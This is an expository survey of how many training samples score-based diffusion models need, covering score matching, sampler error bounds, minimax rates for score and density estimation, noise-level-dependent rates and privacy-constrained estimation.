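# How many samples score-based generative models need to learn a high-dimensional density

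## How score-based models learn a distribution and how their error is measured

Score-based generative models, also called diffusion models, learn from a collection of examples to produce new ones of the same kind. Many current image, video and audio generators work this way, and biologists use them to design proteins. Mathematically, the examples are n independent draws from an unknown probability distribution over vectors with d coordinates, and the model must generate new draws from that distribution. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, and pictures of ordinary size have hundreds of thousands of coordinates or more. In the worst case, the number of examples any method needs grows exponentially with d, which would make even small pictures infeasible to learn. Diffusion models nevertheless produce convincing pictures from training sets far smaller than the worst case requires.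 Since about 2020, theorists have studied how n must grow with d and under what conditions the growth is no longer exponential.

### Adding noise and running the process backwards

The method starts by destroying the data. The forward process takes a data point X_0, shrinks it slowly towards zero and adds Gaussian noise as it goes. At noise level t the result is

X_t = e^(−t) X_0 + σ_t Z, with σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t),

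where Z is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. At t = 0 this is the data point itself. By t = 5 less than one per cent of the original signal remains, and X_t is close to a standard Gaussian vector whatever the data were. The same process can be written as a stochastic differential equation (SDE), dX = −X dt + √2 dB, in which B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Some authors run the clock at half speed, as Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, do. Their factor is e^(−t/2), and only constants change.

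X_t has probability density p_t. The score at noise level t is ∇ log p_t(x), the gradient of the log density. It is a vector field that points towards higher density at each point x.

Two points on a line are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose the data equal −1 or +1, each with probability one half. Then p_t consists of two Gaussian bumps centred at −e^(−t) and +e^(−t), and the score is

∇ log p_t(x) = (e^(−t) tanh(e^(−t) x / σ_t²) − x) / σ_t².

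The tanh term is the average value of X_0 given that the noised point is at x. At t = 0.05 and x = 0.5, the score is about 4.7, a strong push to the right, because a lightly noised point at 0.5 almost certainly started at +1. At t = 2, the score at the same point is −0.5, a mild pull towards zero, because the noise has removed nearly all information about the starting point. The two bumps in the density merge into one at t ≈ 0.35, when the score near zero changes from pushing points apart to pulling them together.

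Knowing the score at every noise level is enough to undo the noise. A classical theorem on the time reversal of diffusions shows that the forward process, watched backwards from a large level T, is again a diffusion, with an extra drift along the score:

dY = [Y + 2 ∇ log p_t(Y)] dr + √2 dB, where t = T − r and r runs from 0 to T.

If Y starts with the distribution p_T, it ends with the distribution of the data. In the two-point example, Y starts as an almost Gaussian number and moves mostly at random until the noise level is low enough for the outward push to dominate, then heads for −1 or +1. This process, the SDE sampler, adds fresh noise at each step. Removing the noise and halving the push from the score gives an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dY = [Y + ∇ log p_t(Y)] dr, whose solutions have the same distribution as the SDE's at every noise level. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026),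 in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, plot both samplers for a mixture of two Gaussians on a line. The ODE paths are smooth and never cross, the SDE paths are jagged, and both sets fill the same two bands at the end.

### Learning the score by removing noise

Nobody knows the score of the distribution of photographs, so a neural network has to estimate it. The standard procedure is denoising score matching. Training takes an example X_0, picks a noise level, forms X_t with a random Z, and adjusts the network's output v_t(X_t) to reduce the average of

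‖v_t(X_t) + Z/σ_t‖².

The network is thus trained to predict −Z/σ_t, which is the added noise up to a known factor, from the noisy vector alone. It cannot do so exactly, because many combinations of data and noise give the same X_t. Under squared error, the best prediction at a point x is the average of −Z/σ_t over all those combinations, and this average equals the score. The density p_t(x) is an average of Gaussian bumps, one for each possible X_0. The gradient of each bump at x is its height times −(x − e^(−t) X_0)/σ_t², and this second factor equals −Z/σ_t. The score is the average of these gradients divided by p_t(x), so it is an average of −Z/σ_t weighted by the probability of each X_0 given x. This identity is called Tweedie's formula.

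The training loss therefore equals the score error (the mean squared distance between v_t and the true score, averaged over the noised data) plus a constant that does not depend on the network. Lowering the loss lowers the score error, and we can compute the loss from samples alone. But the constant is large when t is small. For data with a density, Mirafzali and Marinescu put it at about d/σ_t², which is a variance of about 50 per coordinate at t = 0.01. The regression targets thus vary widely around the score at the noise levels where the score carries the finest detail of the data. For this reason, both practitioners and theorists end generation at a small positive noise level δ. They call this early stopping, but it is unrelated to stopping training early.

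### A perfect fit returns the training set

All of this supposes an average over the true distribution. Real training averages over n examples x_1, …, x_n, and with unlimited freedom the minimiser of that loss has a closed form:

(e^(−t) Σ w_i(x) x_i − x) / σ_t²,

where the weight w_i(x) is proportional to exp(−‖x − e^(−t) x_i‖² / (2σ_t²)) and the weights sum to 1. This is the empirical score, the exact score of the noised training set. Reversing the forward process with it gives back what that process started from, which is the training set.

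In the two-point example, suppose the true distribution is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and the n = 2 examples happen to fall at −1 and +1. The true score is −x at every noise level, since the forward process leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, while the empirical score is the tanh formula above. At x = 0.5, the true score is −0.5, and the empirical score is −0.4998 at t = 2 but +4.7 at t = 0.05. Two examples therefore give a good estimate of the score at high noise but a very poor one at low noise, where the empirical score drives every path into one of the examples.

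*A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* (Li, Chen and Li, 2024) proves that the SDE sampler with the empirical score and no early stopping returns a training point picked uniformly at random as T goes to infinity. With early stopping at δ, it returns, up to a small error, a training point blurred by Gaussian noise of width σ_δ. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, sampling with the exact empirical score produced blurred copies of training pictures.

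A diffusion model that produces anything new must therefore have minimized its training loss imperfectly, in a way that helps it generalize. The network's architecture, its size or the length of training may limit the fit, and trained networks do reproduce their examples when the training set is small relative to their capacity. Theorems have to impose such a limit explicitly, either by restricting the network to a class of functions too small to contain the empirical score or by replacing it with a formula that smooths the training points by a chosen width. The resulting sample sizes depend on that choice as well as on the data.

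### Two distances between distributions

Judging the output requires a distance between the distribution of the generated points and that of the data. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the TV is 0.01, the probability that a single sample has any given property differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions. This is a strong guarantee, but TV does not measure how far apart the points are. Point masses at 0 and 0.001 have a TV of 1, as do point masses at 0 and 1,000.

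This matters when the data lie exactly on a surface, such as a sphere in three dimensions. The SDE sampler ends by adding Gaussian noise, so its output has a density over the whole space and lands on the surface with probability 0. The data lie on the surface with probability 1, so TV equals 1 however good the model is.

For such data, theorists use the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1), the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Formally, it is the minimum of the mean of ‖x − y‖ over all ways of pairing a draw x from one distribution with a draw y from the other. Outputs that fall slightly off the surface add little to W1, but W1 is insensitive to fine detail. Take the uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1 and add a ripple, giving 1 + sin(2πx/λ), with a whole number of waves. The W1 distance between the two densities is λ/(2π),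 which vanishes as the waves get shorter, while TV stays at 1/π ≈ 0.32 for every λ. A model could therefore miss a short-wave ripple entirely and still have a small W1 error. W1 is also measured in the units of the data, so an error of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the data's scale. It responds strongly to a few outputs that land very far away, whereas TV depends only on what fraction of the outputs they make up.

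A common compromise combines the two by bounding TV between the output and the slightly noised data distribution p_δ, which always has a density, and separately bounding the small distance between p_δ and the data. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for data of bounded size, measuring the second distance in W2, a root-mean-square version of W1.

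### How score error becomes output error

A real sampler differs from the exact reverse process in three respects. It starts from a standard Gaussian because p_T is unknown, it uses the learned score, and it moves in N steps of length h = T/N. Chen and colleagues show that the errors from these sources add up. Up to a constant factor, the TV between output and data is at most

e^(−T) √KL + (L √(dh) + L m h) √T + ε_score √T.

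The three terms are the starting error, the step error and the contribution of the score error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data from a standard Gaussian, which measures how easily one can tell the two distributions apart from samples. L bounds how quickly the score changes from place to place, m² is the mean squared length of a data vector, and ε_score² is the score error. The bound assumes little else about the data, which may have any number of separate clusters.

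The starting error is easy to bound. If the same learned sampler is run once from a standard Gaussian and once from p_T, the two output distributions are no further apart than the two starting distributions, because processing two distributions by the same rule can never make them easier to tell apart. The distance between the starting distributions shrinks like e^(−T), a factor of about 0.00005 at T = 10.

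To bound the effect of the score error, we compare the learned sampler with the true reverse process over one short step of length h, with both processes started from p_T. Each process moves by its drift and then adds Gaussian noise of variance 2h in every coordinate. From the same current point, the two resulting Gaussians differ only in their centres, by 2h times e, the difference between the learned and true scores at that point. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, which here is (2h‖e‖)²/(4h) = h‖e‖². The divergences of successive steps add up, so the KL divergence over the whole path is the sum of h‖e‖² over all steps, averaged over the paths of the true reverse process. This equals T times the score error ε_score². Girsanov's theorem is the exact form of this calculation in continuous time.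 The output is only the endpoint of a path, and discarding the rest cannot increase the divergence. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then gives a TV of at most ε_score √(T/2).

The average in this sum runs over paths of the true reverse process, which at noise level t have the distribution p_t, the same one over which the training loss averages. The network's errors in places that noised data almost never reach therefore add almost nothing to the sum. Earlier proofs had to assume accuracy everywhere, or control the error along the sampler's own paths, where training does not guarantee that it is small. Girsanov's theorem requires a technical condition that can fail under such weak assumptions, and Chen and colleagues use an approximation argument to avoid this problem. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the same comparison of paths also connects training to likelihood,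 because matching the scores at all noise levels brings the two path distributions together and so implicitly raises the probability that the model assigns to the data.

The argument needs the noise that both processes share, so it does not cover the ODE sampler. Mirafzali and Marinescu report a counterexample showing that a small score error alone does not guarantee a small TV for a deterministic sampler. Theorems for ODE samplers also require the derivatives of the learned score to be accurate.

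Only the last of the three terms depends on the training data. The other two can be made smaller with more computation, by running from a higher T in finer steps, and how many steps that takes is a separate question. Generating from a distribution therefore requires at most as many training samples as learning its score accurately enough, but the required accuracy is high. If T = 10 and the last term may contribute at most 0.1 to the TV, the derivation allows a score error of 0.002. This error is a squared length summed over all coordinates, so for a picture with d = 3,072 it averages less than a millionth per coordinate.

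### Where score error and output quality come apart

A small score error is sufficient but not necessary for a good output. For example, if the data have a standard Gaussian distribution in the plane, the true score is −x. Suppose the learned score is −x + b Jx, where J rotates a vector by 90 degrees. The error at each point is tangent to the circle through that point centred on the origin. The density is constant on each such circle, so the error only makes probability mass circulate, and in continuous time the output distribution is exactly right. The score error is 2b², which can be arbitrarily large.

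*Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) generalizes this by splitting any error field into a gradient part, which moves probability mass between regions, and a circulating part, which does not change the density. The paper's bound on the KL divergence has the same form as the one from Girsanov's theorem but contains only the gradient part. The usual bound is loose because it compares whole paths, and two processes can follow different paths while having the same distribution at every moment. The paper also proves that in two or more dimensions, no increasing function of the score error is a lower bound on the output error. In one dimension, the error has no circulating part, so the distinction disappears.

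When Khelifa and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, the gradient part of the error fell by a factor of about 100, while the circulating part rose early, levelled off and ended up as nearly all of the remaining error. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the gradient part had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 with a standard measure of image quality at all three network sizes they tried. The correlations for the full score error were 0.76, 0.89 and 0.94, with the lowest value for the smallest network. Their estimate of the gradient part comes from a second, finite network and can only be too low, so the circulating share is somewhat overstated. Still, given these results, a proof that the score is hard to learn to a given accuracy does not by itself prove that the distribution is equally hard to generate.

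Li and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a model can have a small error while merely copying its training data. They prove that the empirical score is close to the true score once n is large enough, so the TV to p_δ is small even though every output is still a blurred training point. For Gaussian data, the sample size in their theorem contains the factor (1/(2δ))^((d+4)/2), which at δ = 0.01 is 125,000 for d = 2 and about 2 × 10^20 for d = 20. At such sizes the blurred points overlap so densely that copying is a much weaker objection. If the TV is small for a given training set, a fresh draw from p_δ falls near some training point almost as often as a generated one does, and the reuse of training points shows only over many outputs. At realistic sample sizes the empirical score is far from the true one at low noise, as the example with two points showed, and measuring the score error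 on fresh data reveals this. The training loss does favour copying, because the empirical score minimises it.

### From rates to sample sizes

The sample complexity of a problem is the number n of training samples needed to bring the error below a target ε. Statisticians usually state results as a rate at which the error falls with n. If the error is at most C n^(−a), then it is below ε as soon as n ≥ (C/ε)^(1/a), so a rate n^(−a) corresponds to a sample complexity of order ε^(−1/a). Halving the error takes four times as much data at the rate n^(−1/2) and about a thousand times as much at n^(−1/10). Some theorems bound a squared error instead, such as the squared score error. If the squared error falls as n^(−b), the error falls as n^(−b/2) and the sample complexity is of order ε^(−2/b).

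The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve over a class of distributions, given n samples. It depends on the class and on the distance used to measure error, but not on any particular method. A method is minimax optimal if its worst-case error over the class falls at that rate, possibly up to logarithmic factors.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, quote the benchmark for smooth densities. If the density has smoothness s (roughly, s bounded derivatives), diffusion models reach a TV of ε with about ε^(−(d+2s)/s) samples, and no method does better in the worst case except for logarithmic factors. The corresponding rate is n^(−s/(d+2s)). The exponent equals 2 + d/s. The 2 is what even a problem with a few unknown numbers would cost, and d/s is the price of dimension.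 Setting the constants to 1, which flatters the method, and taking ε = 0.1 gives these sample sizes:

| Dimension d | Smoothness s = 2 | Smoothness s = d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10^52 | 1,000 |

In the middle column, sample complexity grows exponentially with the dimension, which is the curse of dimensionality. In the last column, the exponent stays at 3 because the smoothness grows in step with the dimension. The constants hidden in the rate may still grow quickly with d.

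A minimax rate describes the hardest distribution in a class, so a particular distribution, such as that of photographs, may be easier to learn, and a smaller class can have a much better rate. For example, Wu and Cai prove that when the data lie on a union of flat subspaces of dimension at most k, a diffusion model needs about ε^(−max(k,2)) samples to reach a W1 distance of ε. The exponent does not depend on the number of coordinates d. Their proof uses a score estimate built from a smoothing formula instead of a trained network, so it shows that this many samples can be enough, but not that ordinary training would achieve the same rate.

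## Estimating the score of a smooth density

Estimating a score is a statistical problem that can be studied separately from the neural network and the sampler. Given n points drawn from an unknown density p in d dimensions, the task is to estimate the score ∇ log p with a vector field v. The squared error is the squared distance between v and ∇ log p, averaged over points drawn from p.

Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, determined how fast this error can fall for the broad class of sub-Gaussian densities with Lipschitz scores. A score is Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the points. A standard Gaussian has L = 1. The Lipschitz condition amounts to roughly two bounded derivatives of the density, or s = 2. For any fixed d, the minimax squared error over this class is n^(−2/(d+4)),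 up to logarithmic factors.

Averaging the squared error over p is essential. Two Gaussians on a line with variance 1 and means 0 and 2^(−n) cannot be told apart using n samples, yet their scores differ by 2^(−n) at every point. The unweighted integral of the squared difference over the line is infinite, while its average over p is 4^(−n).

### A kernel estimate with a floor

The estimator that reaches this rate requires no training. It places a Gaussian bump of variance h on each sample and averages the bumps into a kernel density estimate q_h. The estimated score is

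∇q_h(x) / max(q_h(x), n^(−2)).

Without the floor n^(−2) in the denominator, this would be the empirical score of the training set at noise variance h, which is inaccurate far from the data because the nearest sample dominates it. Take n = 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian on a line, with h = 0.063, the value that n^(−2/(d+4)) gives for d = 1. The largest draw is typically about 3.2. At x = 5.2, the formula without the floor gives about −32, while the true score is −5.2. With the floor, the estimate is practically zero, which reduces the error from about 27 to about 5. The floor also distorts the score wherever the density is low, but the sampling error depends on the floor only through its logarithm. A floor as small as n^(−2) is therefore enough to limit the error in the tails, and it adds almost nothing to the error elsewhere.

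Two errors remain. The first, the smoothing error, grows with h, and the second shrinks. Even with unlimited data, q_h would tend to the density of X + √h Z rather than to p, where X comes from p and Z is standard Gaussian noise. The score of this smoothed density at a point y is the average of the true score at X over all X that could have produced y. Since X is about √(hd) away from y, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the squared smoothing error is at most L²hd.

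The second is the sampling error, which comes from having only n points. A bump of variance h covers a volume of order h^(d/2), so about n h^(d/2) samples contribute to the estimate at a typical point. The squared relative error of such a count is one over the count, or 1/(n h^(d/2)). The score is a gradient, and the errors in q_h vary over distances of about √h, so taking the gradient multiplies the squared error by 1/h, giving 1/(n h^(1+d/2)). Wibisono and colleagues make this rigorous with a theorem from empirical Bayes statistics, which removes noise from observations by learning their underlying distribution from the same data. The theorem bounds the difference between the floored scores of two Gaussian mixtures by 1/h times a squared distance between the mixtures, up to logarithms.

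Ignoring constants, the best h makes the two errors equal, so h = 1/(n h^(1+d/2)). This gives h = n^(−2/(d+4)), and the total squared error is of the same order.

For a squared error of 0.1, this balance requires h = 0.1, so each bump is about 0.32 wide. The sampling error is small enough when about 100 samples fall within the volume of one bump. A region of unit size contains 10^(d/2) such volumes, so n is 100 × 10^(d/2). The required number of samples therefore grows tenfold with every two added dimensions, from 10^7 at d = 10 to 10^52 at d = 100.

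These figures set every constant to 1 and omit the factor d and the power of log n in the theorem's upper bound. Including those two factors, with the other constants still set to 1, raises the d = 10 figure from 10^7 to about 4 × 10^22. Part of the increase is natural, because the squared error is a sum over d coordinates, so a total of 0.1 is a stricter target when d is larger.

### Why no estimator does better

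To prove a lower bound, Wibisono and colleagues construct a family of densities that no method can tell apart using n samples. They start from a standard Gaussian and cut the unit cube into cells of side r. In each cell they either add a smooth ripple of height about r² or leave the density unchanged. A ripple of height r² and width r has a slope of order r and a curvature of order 1, so the scores of all these densities are Lipschitz with the same constant, however small r is. With r^(−d) cells, there are 2^(r^(−d)) densities. A standard counting result gives a subfamily, still exponentially large in the number of cells, in which any two members differ in a fixed fraction of the cells. Their scores differ by about r² in mean square.

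An estimator with a squared error well below r² could be used to identify which member of the subfamily produced the samples. By Fano's lemma, nobody can reliably pick one of M candidates unless the samples carry information of order log M, which here is of order r^(−d). One sample carries about r⁴, the square of the ripple's height. Identification therefore fails as long as n r⁴ is below a small multiple of r^(−d), which is the case when r is a small multiple of n^(−1/(d+4)). At that r, the squared error of any estimator is at least of order r² = n^(−2/(d+4)), the same rate as the kernel estimate. With r² = 0.1 and d = 10, there are 10^5 cells and each sample carries 0.01 units of information, so again about 10^7 samples are necessary.

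The theorem holds for each fixed d, with an unspecified factor c(d) in front of the rate. If the squared error is at least c(d) n^(−2/(d+4)), then an error of 0.1 requires at least (c(d)/0.1)^((d+4)/2) samples. At d = 100 that is 10^52 samples if c(d) = 1, about 4.5 × 10^15 if c(d) = 0.2, and only one if c(d) = 0.1. The construction also weakens as d grows. At d = 100 the unit cube holds only about 10^(−47) of a standard Gaussian's probability, so ripples inside it add almost nothing to an error averaged over the density, unless the scores there are enormous. A different base density might avoid this, but the published proof does not use one. The rate therefore describes how the error falls with n in a given dimension. It strongly suggests that the sample complexity grows exponentially with d, but does not prove it. Wibisono and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open a lower bound that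 stays valid when d grows with n.

### When the dimension grows with the sample size

They point to *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (McDonald, 2017) as a model for such a bound, though it treats the density instead of the score. For densities of smoothness s, the worst-case error of any estimator is at least of order (d^d/n^s)^(1/(2s+d)), which makes the dependence on d explicit, and kernel estimates achieve this rate. The error is the L^p distance between the estimated and true densities for some p ≥ 2; for p = 2 this is the square root of the integrated squared difference. The error of kernel estimates still tends to zero if d grows slightly more slowly than log n.

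This lower bound applies only when n exceeds a threshold that grows very fast. One factor in the threshold is at least about 10^37 for d = 10 and s = 2. For smaller n, one can conclude only that the error is at least the bound's value at the threshold, which is about 3 × 10^(−5) or less, ignoring constants. McDonald remarks that the threshold comes from the method of proof. But the theorem as stated does not show that a fixed, moderate error requires exponentially many samples.

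More direct evidence exists for particular estimators and for discrete data. Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, find that a kernel estimate approximates the density well only if n grows exponentially with d. This result covers only one method, but it is relevant because the empirical score produces blurred training points, whose density has this form.

For data that take finitely many values, the score's counterpart is the set of probability ratios between neighbouring states. *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion* (2026) shows that the minimax error for these ratios, measured in the training loss of discrete diffusion models, is of order (number of states)/n once n is large enough. The lower bound comes from summing many small testing problems, in which each ratio contributes an error of order 1/n and the total weight of the ratios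 is of the order of the number of states. The paper notes that without further structure, such as sparsity, n must grow at least in proportion to the number of states. Binary strings of length d have 2^d states, which is about a million at d = 20 and 10^30 at d = 100.

*Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (Gao, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reviews work up to November 2026 on estimating continuous scores. The rates it lists are for fixed dimension, and it mentions no lower bound of the kind that Wibisono and colleagues asked for.

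### Rougher and smoother scores

In classical statistics, the squared error in estimating the r-th derivative of a density with smoothness s shrinks at the rate n^(−2(s−r)/(2s+d)). The score is the first derivative of the density divided by the density, so setting r = 1 suggests the rate n^(−2(s−1)/(2s+d)) for the score. At s = 2, this is the rate above, with exponent 2/(d+4).

For 1 < s < 2, the score is Hölder continuous instead of Lipschitz, so it changes by at most L‖x − y‖^(s−1) between points x and y. Wibisono and colleagues prove that the same floored estimator reaches the predicted rate, and they expect their lower bound to extend to this case. *Learning the score under shape constraints* (Lewis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound with the same exponent in one dimension.

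At a peak of the density, any average with positive weights is too low by an amount proportional to h, however much smoother than Lipschitz the score is. Classical estimators for s > 2 cancel this bias with kernels that are negative in places. Wibisono and colleagues therefore warn that a Gaussian kernel may no longer be optimal for s > 2, and they leave the rate in that case open for their class.

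Dou, Kotekal and colleagues (2024), in *From optimal score matching to optimal sampling*, obtain the predicted rate for every s > 1, but for a different class. Their densities live on the cube [−1, 1]^d, lie between two positive constants there, and have smoothness s inside it. They prove the one-dimensional case in full and sketch the extension to any fixed d. For a squared error of 0.1, again with constants set to 1, the general rate gives these sample sizes:

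| Smoothness s | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10^13 | 10^103 |
| 2 | 10^7 | 10^52 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10^18 |

Densities in this class jump to zero at the edge of the cube, but the jump does not harm the estimate because the score is a ratio, the derivative of the noised density divided by the noised density itself. Just inside or outside the edge of an interval, both are nearly proportional to the height of the original density at the edge. This height therefore cancels, and the estimator does not need an accurate value for it.

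Low-density regions can increase the error far more, because the score divides by the density and few samples land there to correct the estimate. Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with Beta densities on the unit interval, proportional to (x(1 − x))^(a−1) with a > 2, whose scores diverge at both ends. An estimator that extrapolates by a constant or a straight line beyond the smallest and largest samples has a squared error of at least order n^(−(a−2)/a). At a = 2.5 this is n^(−1/5), so a squared error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 samples even in one dimension. These densities are log-concave, meaning that the score never increases. Lewis and colleagues prove that over all continuous log-concave densities the minimax error does not tend to zero, even if the average squared score is bounded. The Lipschitz condition excludes such cases, so it affects whether the error tends to zero as well as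 the exponent.

Assuming a shape for the density, such as log-concavity, can also reduce the number of samples needed. For log-concave densities on the line whose logarithm has smoothness s between 1 and 2, Lewis and colleagues obtain the rate n^(−s/(2s+1)), up to logarithmic factors. At s = 1.5, an error of 0.1 then takes about 460 samples, compared with at least 10,000 when only smoothness is assumed. The advantage disappears at s = 2, where both rates are n^(−2/5).

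Sub-Gaussian tails are not required either. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds for data whose tails decay exponentially or polynomially. For polynomial tails, the bounds match up to logarithmic factors over a range of noise levels, and the rate depends on how fast the tails decay.

### The error at each noise level

A diffusion model needs the score of the noised data as well, and noise makes the problem much easier. Dou and colleagues give the sharp rate at every noise level. They add noise of variance τ without shrinking the data. Rescaling X_t by e^t turns one convention into the other, with τ = e^(2t) − 1, and changes the squared error by a factor of at most 2 for τ ≤ 1. For fixed d and s ≥ 1, the minimax squared error, up to constants, is:

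- 1/(n τ²) for τ > 1
- 1/(n τ^(d/2+1)) for τ between n^(−2/(2s+d)) and 1
- n^(−2(s−1)/(2s+d)) for smaller τ

The middle line is the sampling error of the kernel estimate with h replaced by τ. The forward process has already blurred the target exactly as much as the kernel would, so there is no smoothing error to balance. In this range the empirical score with a floor is optimal, regardless of how smooth p is. Below n^(−2/(2s+d)), the noise blurs too little to average out the sampling error, so the estimator must add its own smoothing, and its accuracy is limited by the smoothness of p. The two formulas agree at the boundary.

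The lower bound again uses ripples. Noise smooths away any ripple much narrower than √τ, so Dou and colleagues make the ripples at least that wide. They must also allow for the statistician seeing the clean samples, which carry more information about p than noised ones would.

With d = 10 and s = 2, the sample sizes for a squared error of 0.1 fall steeply with the noise:

| Noise variance τ | Noise level t | Samples for squared error 0.1 |
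|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | up to 0.05 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 640 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 10 |

The constants are again set to 1, but the true ones grow with d, so the last rows are too optimistic. The steepness comes from the power τ^6, so it does not depend on the constants. Most of the statistical difficulty of estimating the score of a smooth density therefore occurs in a narrow range of low noise levels. The reverse process passes through this range quickly, so the generated distribution can be more accurate than the low-noise scores suggest.

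Dou and colleagues also cover s < 1, where the density need not have a derivative and the noise-free score may not exist. At low noise, the best possible squared error is of order τ^(s−1), which grows without limit as τ falls. An estimator that ignores the data and returns the score of a noised uniform distribution achieves this rate.

### Estimating scores under a privacy constraint

Copying training examples is a privacy risk when the data are medical records, for instance. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that a change to any single example alters the distribution of the procedure's output only slightly. A parameter α measures the permitted change, and a smaller α means stronger privacy. Gao and colleagues prove that for sub-Gaussian densities with Hölder scores, the minimax squared error under this constraint is

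max(n^(−2(s−1)/(2s+d)), (nα)^(−2(s−1)/(s+d)))

up to logarithmic factors, where s − 1 is the Hölder exponent of the score. The first term is the rate without privacy. With Lipschitz scores, privacy does not change the rate as long as α is at least n^(−2/(d+4)). At d = 10 and n = 10^7, this threshold is 0.1. Tightening α to 0.01 raises the number of samples for a squared error of 0.1 from 10^7 to 10^8, constants aside. The estimator writes the score in terms of smooth piecewise polynomials and draws their coefficients at random, with a distribution that favours a good fit. Its running time is polynomial in n. In the authors' experiments, the error fell at the predicted rate or faster.

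### From scores back to densities

Accurate scores are enough to generate samples. Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning*, show that they are also enough to compute the density, which makes it possible to compare the difficulty of the two tasks. Their argument rests on an identity that earlier authors had found in several forms. Write s_t for the score at noise level t, fix a point x_0, and let X_t = e^(−t) x_0 + σ_t Z be its noised version. Then

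log p(x_0) = E[log p_T(X_T)] − dT − ∫ E[‖s_t(X_t)‖² + (2/σ_t) s_t(X_t)·Z] dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to T and the averages are over the noise Z. The integrand is the denoising score matching loss at the single data point x_0, up to a term that does not involve the score. As T grows, the first term on the right approaches a known constant, −(d/2) log(2πe). Anyone who has the scores at all noise levels can thus calculate the log-density at x_0 by noising x_0 many times and averaging.

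We can check this formula on a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose score is −x at every noise level. The integral equals (x_0² − 1)(1 − e^(−2T))/2 − T, and the first term on the right-hand side is −½ log(2π) − ½(1 + e^(−2T)(x_0² − 1)). In the full sum, all terms in T cancel, leaving the exact log-density, −½ log(2π) − x_0²/2.

Substituting estimated scores into the identity gives an approximate log-density, which Chewi and colleagues prove is accurate except on a set of small probability. Estimating the scores across all noise levels is therefore at least as hard as estimating the density in this sense, in both sample size and computing time, up to the losses in the reduction. McDonald's bound does not carry over automatically, because it measures error differently.

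For distributions with finitely many unknown parameters, estimating the scores is no harder than estimating the density in the limit of large n. The identity makes the training loss, summed over noise levels, equal to the negative log-likelihood plus a constant and a term that vanishes as T grows, so minimising the loss over the family is nearly the same as maximum likelihood. Chewi and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same limiting error, the smallest that any unbiased estimator can have. This result depends on using the noised scores. If a density consists of two distant bumps with unknown weights, the noise-free score close to either bump hardly depends on the weights, so matching that score alone estimates them very poorly. At higher noise the bumps overlap, and the score between them depends on which is heavier.

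The converse fails at zero noise, because an accurate density estimate can have a very inaccurate score. For example, changing the uniform density on the unit interval to 1 + 0.01 sin(2πx/0.001) changes it by only 0.003 in TV. The uniform density has a score of zero, while the rippled one has a mean squared score of about 2,000. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 shrinks the ripple by a factor of almost 400 million, which makes the two scores practically equal away from the ends of the interval.

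The empirical Bayes theorem behind the kernel estimate shows this more generally. At noise variance τ, the squared score error is at most about 1/τ times the squared density error, up to logarithmic factors. This limits how much harder it is to estimate the score of a smooth density than the density itself. At d = 10, s = 2 and n = 10^7, the best squared TV error is about 0.01 and the best squared score error at zero noise is about 0.1, again with constants set to 1. The ratio of ten equals 1/τ at τ = 0.1, the noise variance below which the smoothness of the data begins to matter.

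## Rates for the generated distribution when only smoothness is assumed

The score of a smooth density is hardest to estimate at low noise, but the reverse process spends little time there. Dou and colleagues show that below the noise variance n^(−2/(2s+d)), the best squared score error is n^(−2(s−1)/(2s+d)). The bound from Girsanov's theorem multiplies this error by the time it lasts, so this range of noise contributes n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Higher noise levels add a term of the same order. The TV between output and data is then at most about the square root, n^(−s/(2s+d)). With d = 10, s = 2, n = 10^7 and all constants set to 1, a squared score error of 0.1 lasts for a time of about 0.1, which gives a TV bound of √0.01 = 0.1.

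No other way of generating data has a better worst-case rate over densities of smoothness s. A trained sampler's output distribution is itself an estimate of the data distribution, so lower bounds for density estimation apply to samplers too. These bounds use the same kind of ripples as the lower bound for scores. In a density of smoothness s, a ripple of width r can be about r^s high. It is impossible to tell from the samples which cells contain ripples as long as n r^(2s) is below the number of cells, r^(−d). At the largest such width, r = n^(−1/(2s+d)), the undetected ripples cause a TV error of about r^s = n^(−s/(2s+d)).

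Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, were the first to prove that a diffusion model with a trained neural network reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the first theorem assumes

Oko and colleagues assume that the data density is supported on the cube [−1, 1]^d and stays between two positive constants, 1/C and C, everywhere on it. They measure the density's smoothness s in a Besov norm, which averages finite differences over the cube instead of bounding derivatives at every point. Besov classes include the more familiar Hölder and Sobolev classes and, for small s, densities with jumps.

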